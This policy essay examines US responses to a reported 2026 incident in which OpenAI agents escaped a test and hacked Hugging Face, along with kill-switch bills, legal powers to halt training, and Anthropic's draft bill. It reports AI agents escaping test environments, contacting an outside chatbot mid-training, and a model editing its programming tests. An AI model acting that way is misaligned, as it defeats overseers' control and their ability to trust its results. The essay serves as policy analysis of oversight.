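Publicity clearly prompted the attorneys general to write in August. Their letter (Iowa Attorney General's office, 2026) takes its facts from news reports and the two companies' public accounts. They demanded, without a court order, that OpenAI preserve evidence and stop tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until it could run them safely. The demand could have backfired, because a company that stopped testing its models' hacking abilities would know less about how dangerous they were.

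The AI Kill Switch Act was probably less of a response to the attack. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Two days is very little time to write a bill, and this one might not cover the Hugging Face attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill applies to systems that companies offer to others and leaves out incidents during structured testing. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, and one of the models was unreleased. This suggests that the sponsors had written most of the bill before they heard about the attack. The bill was still in committee on 26 November.

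California's investigation is the better example of publicity leading to action, though law enforcement would have known about the attack anyway because Hugging Face had reported it to the FBI. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state says in its complaint that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but told investigators about more than 80. If so, officials who could compel answers learned of about three times as many incidents as the public did.

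The state relies on general laws against public nuisances and unfair business practices. As Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, reports, it wants a court to make OpenAI change how it operates. It also wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be:

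80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

Such a sum would hardly affect OpenAI, so the order to change its practices matters much more. No court has yet tested the allegations. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified.

Even a developer watching its own system can be slow to respond, as one alleged incident illustrates. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent escaped its test environment during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, according to the complaint, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two hours before staff intervened. Members of the public watching the same logs would first have had to persuade someone at OpenAI to act.

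### A resignation that 100 million people saw

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. People took his warning seriously because he had worked at both companies and because two of Anthropic's senior safety researchers publicly supported much of it.

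Politicians responded the next day. IBTimes Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* quotes senators as far apart politically as Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders calling the risks serious. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay urging slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. Trump dismissed their calls two days later and described the claim that AI would destroy the world as a "hoax".

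On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy tried to fast-track a bill requiring an emergency off switch on advanced models. The procedure he used needs every senator's consent, and Rand Paul objected. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul feared the rule might extend to software such as prescription checkers and wanted a committee to study the subject first. By the end of the month, California's governor had ordered research into a kill switch, and AI companies had signed the voluntary White House accord. In early December, Congress still had not passed a law on frontier AI.

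The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the posts with getting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. These are probably John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Cruz, who revived a safety bill that month. But the article also says that the resignation "reignited" a bipartisan push, so the effort was not new. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to proposing a bill*, citing the news outlet Punchbowl, says that disagreements with Anthropic had put the three senators' agreement on hold. The other main proposals also predated the resignation. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) dates the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act to July, and Sanders's plan to ban superintelligence to 3 September. Coxon therefore made existing bills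 more urgent but did not cause them.

The resignation might have had a larger effect on the midterm elections in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Nobody can tell how much of that influence was due to Coxon, and some of these voters may have cared mainly about a data centre near their home. The new Congress meets in January, four months after he resigned.

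### The legal power to halt training

No American law clearly lets an official stop a training run because the model might be dangerous. In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concluded that robust oversight would almost certainly need new legislation. It listed older laws that the government might adapt in the meantime, such as export controls and the Defense Production Act. The Defense Production Act is an awkward fit because, as Lawfare points out, Congress designed its main powers for steel mills and tank factories.

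On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered the company's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone that night. The department relaxed the controls on 30 June, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce.

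The department can impose such controls immediately by sending a company a letter. Lawfare describes the June order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports doubts about whether the law allows it. The order applied to the use of finished models, so a developer could apparently obey a similar order and continue a training run with American staff.

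State courts might be able to stop training, but this is untested. On 14 October, eight states sued OpenAI, mainly over harm to young users. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the states also want to restrict it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. A judge would have to accept that consumer protection and nuisance laws extend that far. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict or recall a model, but only once it is on the market.

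The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would create a more direct power by letting the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October, Politico revealed that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own draft bill. To stop a model under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., that the model posed an imminent risk of a catastrophe, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. The thresholds for a catastrophe would be the same as in California's act, 50 people or $1 billion. No other federal agency could halt a model's development, release or internal use.

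Wiblin adds that the commerce secretary would personally have to approve a detailed case that explains how and when the catastrophe could happen and why nothing less restrictive would prevent it. The judge would decide afresh, without giving the department's expertise any special weight. An order would expire after 45 days. To renew it, the department would have to prove its whole case again, so it would have to win four times to stop a model for six months.

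Public records would rarely provide the evidence for such a case. Transcripts of a model editing its programming tests might show that nobody should trust it, but not that a disaster was imminent. Wiblin doubts that even a credible 10% chance of human extinction next year would clearly qualify.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, on the blog thezvi. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial, so courts should apply a standard strict enough to prevent abuse, but not so strict that nobody could ever use the power. He compared it to emergency orders on workplace safety. He also pointed out that a court could stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, and that the government would keep its export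 controls and national security powers.

Anthropic has good reason to fear abuse, since the Commerce Department took its best models offline four months earlier. Wiblin accepts that hostile officials might use a broad power to extract political concessions while ignoring dangerous research. He suggests letting state attorneys general apply to the same court, so that the process relies less on one official but still requires a judge. Mowshowitz would rather let the government stop a model first and argue in court afterwards. He notes that workplace safety law already lets a judge issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer.

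Others were divided. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, on the same blog, quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calling the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns. Calvin thought passing it would leave people less protected than they are now, partly because it would override state laws on disclosure, audits and incident reporting. The draft also listed halting dangerous models among the powers states would lose, although a drafting gap seems to have left that clause without effect.

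Within days, Cimino promised to clarify that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate companies' ability to shut models down. The leak almost certainly caused this, because critics could not have objected to a text they had never seen. However, drafts usually change before they become law, and according to Wiblin, Anthropic had still not offered to let states halt training themselves. Public pressure had not changed how anyone trained a model.

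### Watching without a way to decide

People who expect frontier research to end in catastrophe unless it stops have a strong objection to relying on visibility. If nobody can stop a company, as with the imagined laboratory that streams every screen, better information would mainly help people understand the danger they were in.

Plan A answers part of this objection by giving national regulators the power to ban dangerous methods. It leaves a gap when those regulators disagree, which 1a3orn criticises in the essay *AI 2040*. In the plan's example, a Chinese breakthrough in 2031 could let models keep learning while they work. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The US president telephones Xi Jinping, they bargain, threaten and yell at each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too.

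1a3orn objects that international agreements are supposed to replace this kind of contest with rules, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure does. Under Plan A, each country could destroy the other's computing power as a last resort, so governments would want to know what would happen before that point. In nuclear deterrence, radar can show both sides whether anyone has launched a missile. There is no equally clear signal that a training method is dangerous, and experts who read the same public records may disagree.

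Kokotajlo replied that the plan's authors had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. He thinks nations would have to "muddle through" case by case, but that doing so with open research would still be a significant improvement on the present. 1a3orn answered that the lack of structure would discourage governments from signing.

Kokotajlo is right that leaders would argue from better evidence than they have now. But in his scenario the breakthrough is already public when they start arguing, so a covert project could copy it before they agreed on a ban. The two countries could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance to pause any disputed method until both regulators approve it. This would stop work on the method at monitored sites during the argument, but it would also let either country block the other's research for selfish reasons.

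### Visible progress can speed up rivals

People may also respond to a rival's visible progress by trying to overtake the rival. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, the United States created NASA within ten months. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced a competing chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks later. Neither the United States nor Google needed to see how its rival had done it. Other developers learned from OpenAI's loss figures that large improvements in pretraining were possible, which may have encouraged them to spend more on finding their own.

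Secrecy can have the same effect when people imagine that a rival is further ahead than it is. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union had a large lead in long-range missiles, which helped justify building more American ones. By 1961, satellite photographs had helped show that the Soviet Union had only a few. Visibility is therefore more likely to calm a race when the supposed leader is not ahead. American AI developers seem to be ahead of Chinese ones, so publishing their progress would probably spur Chinese rivals more than it reassured them.
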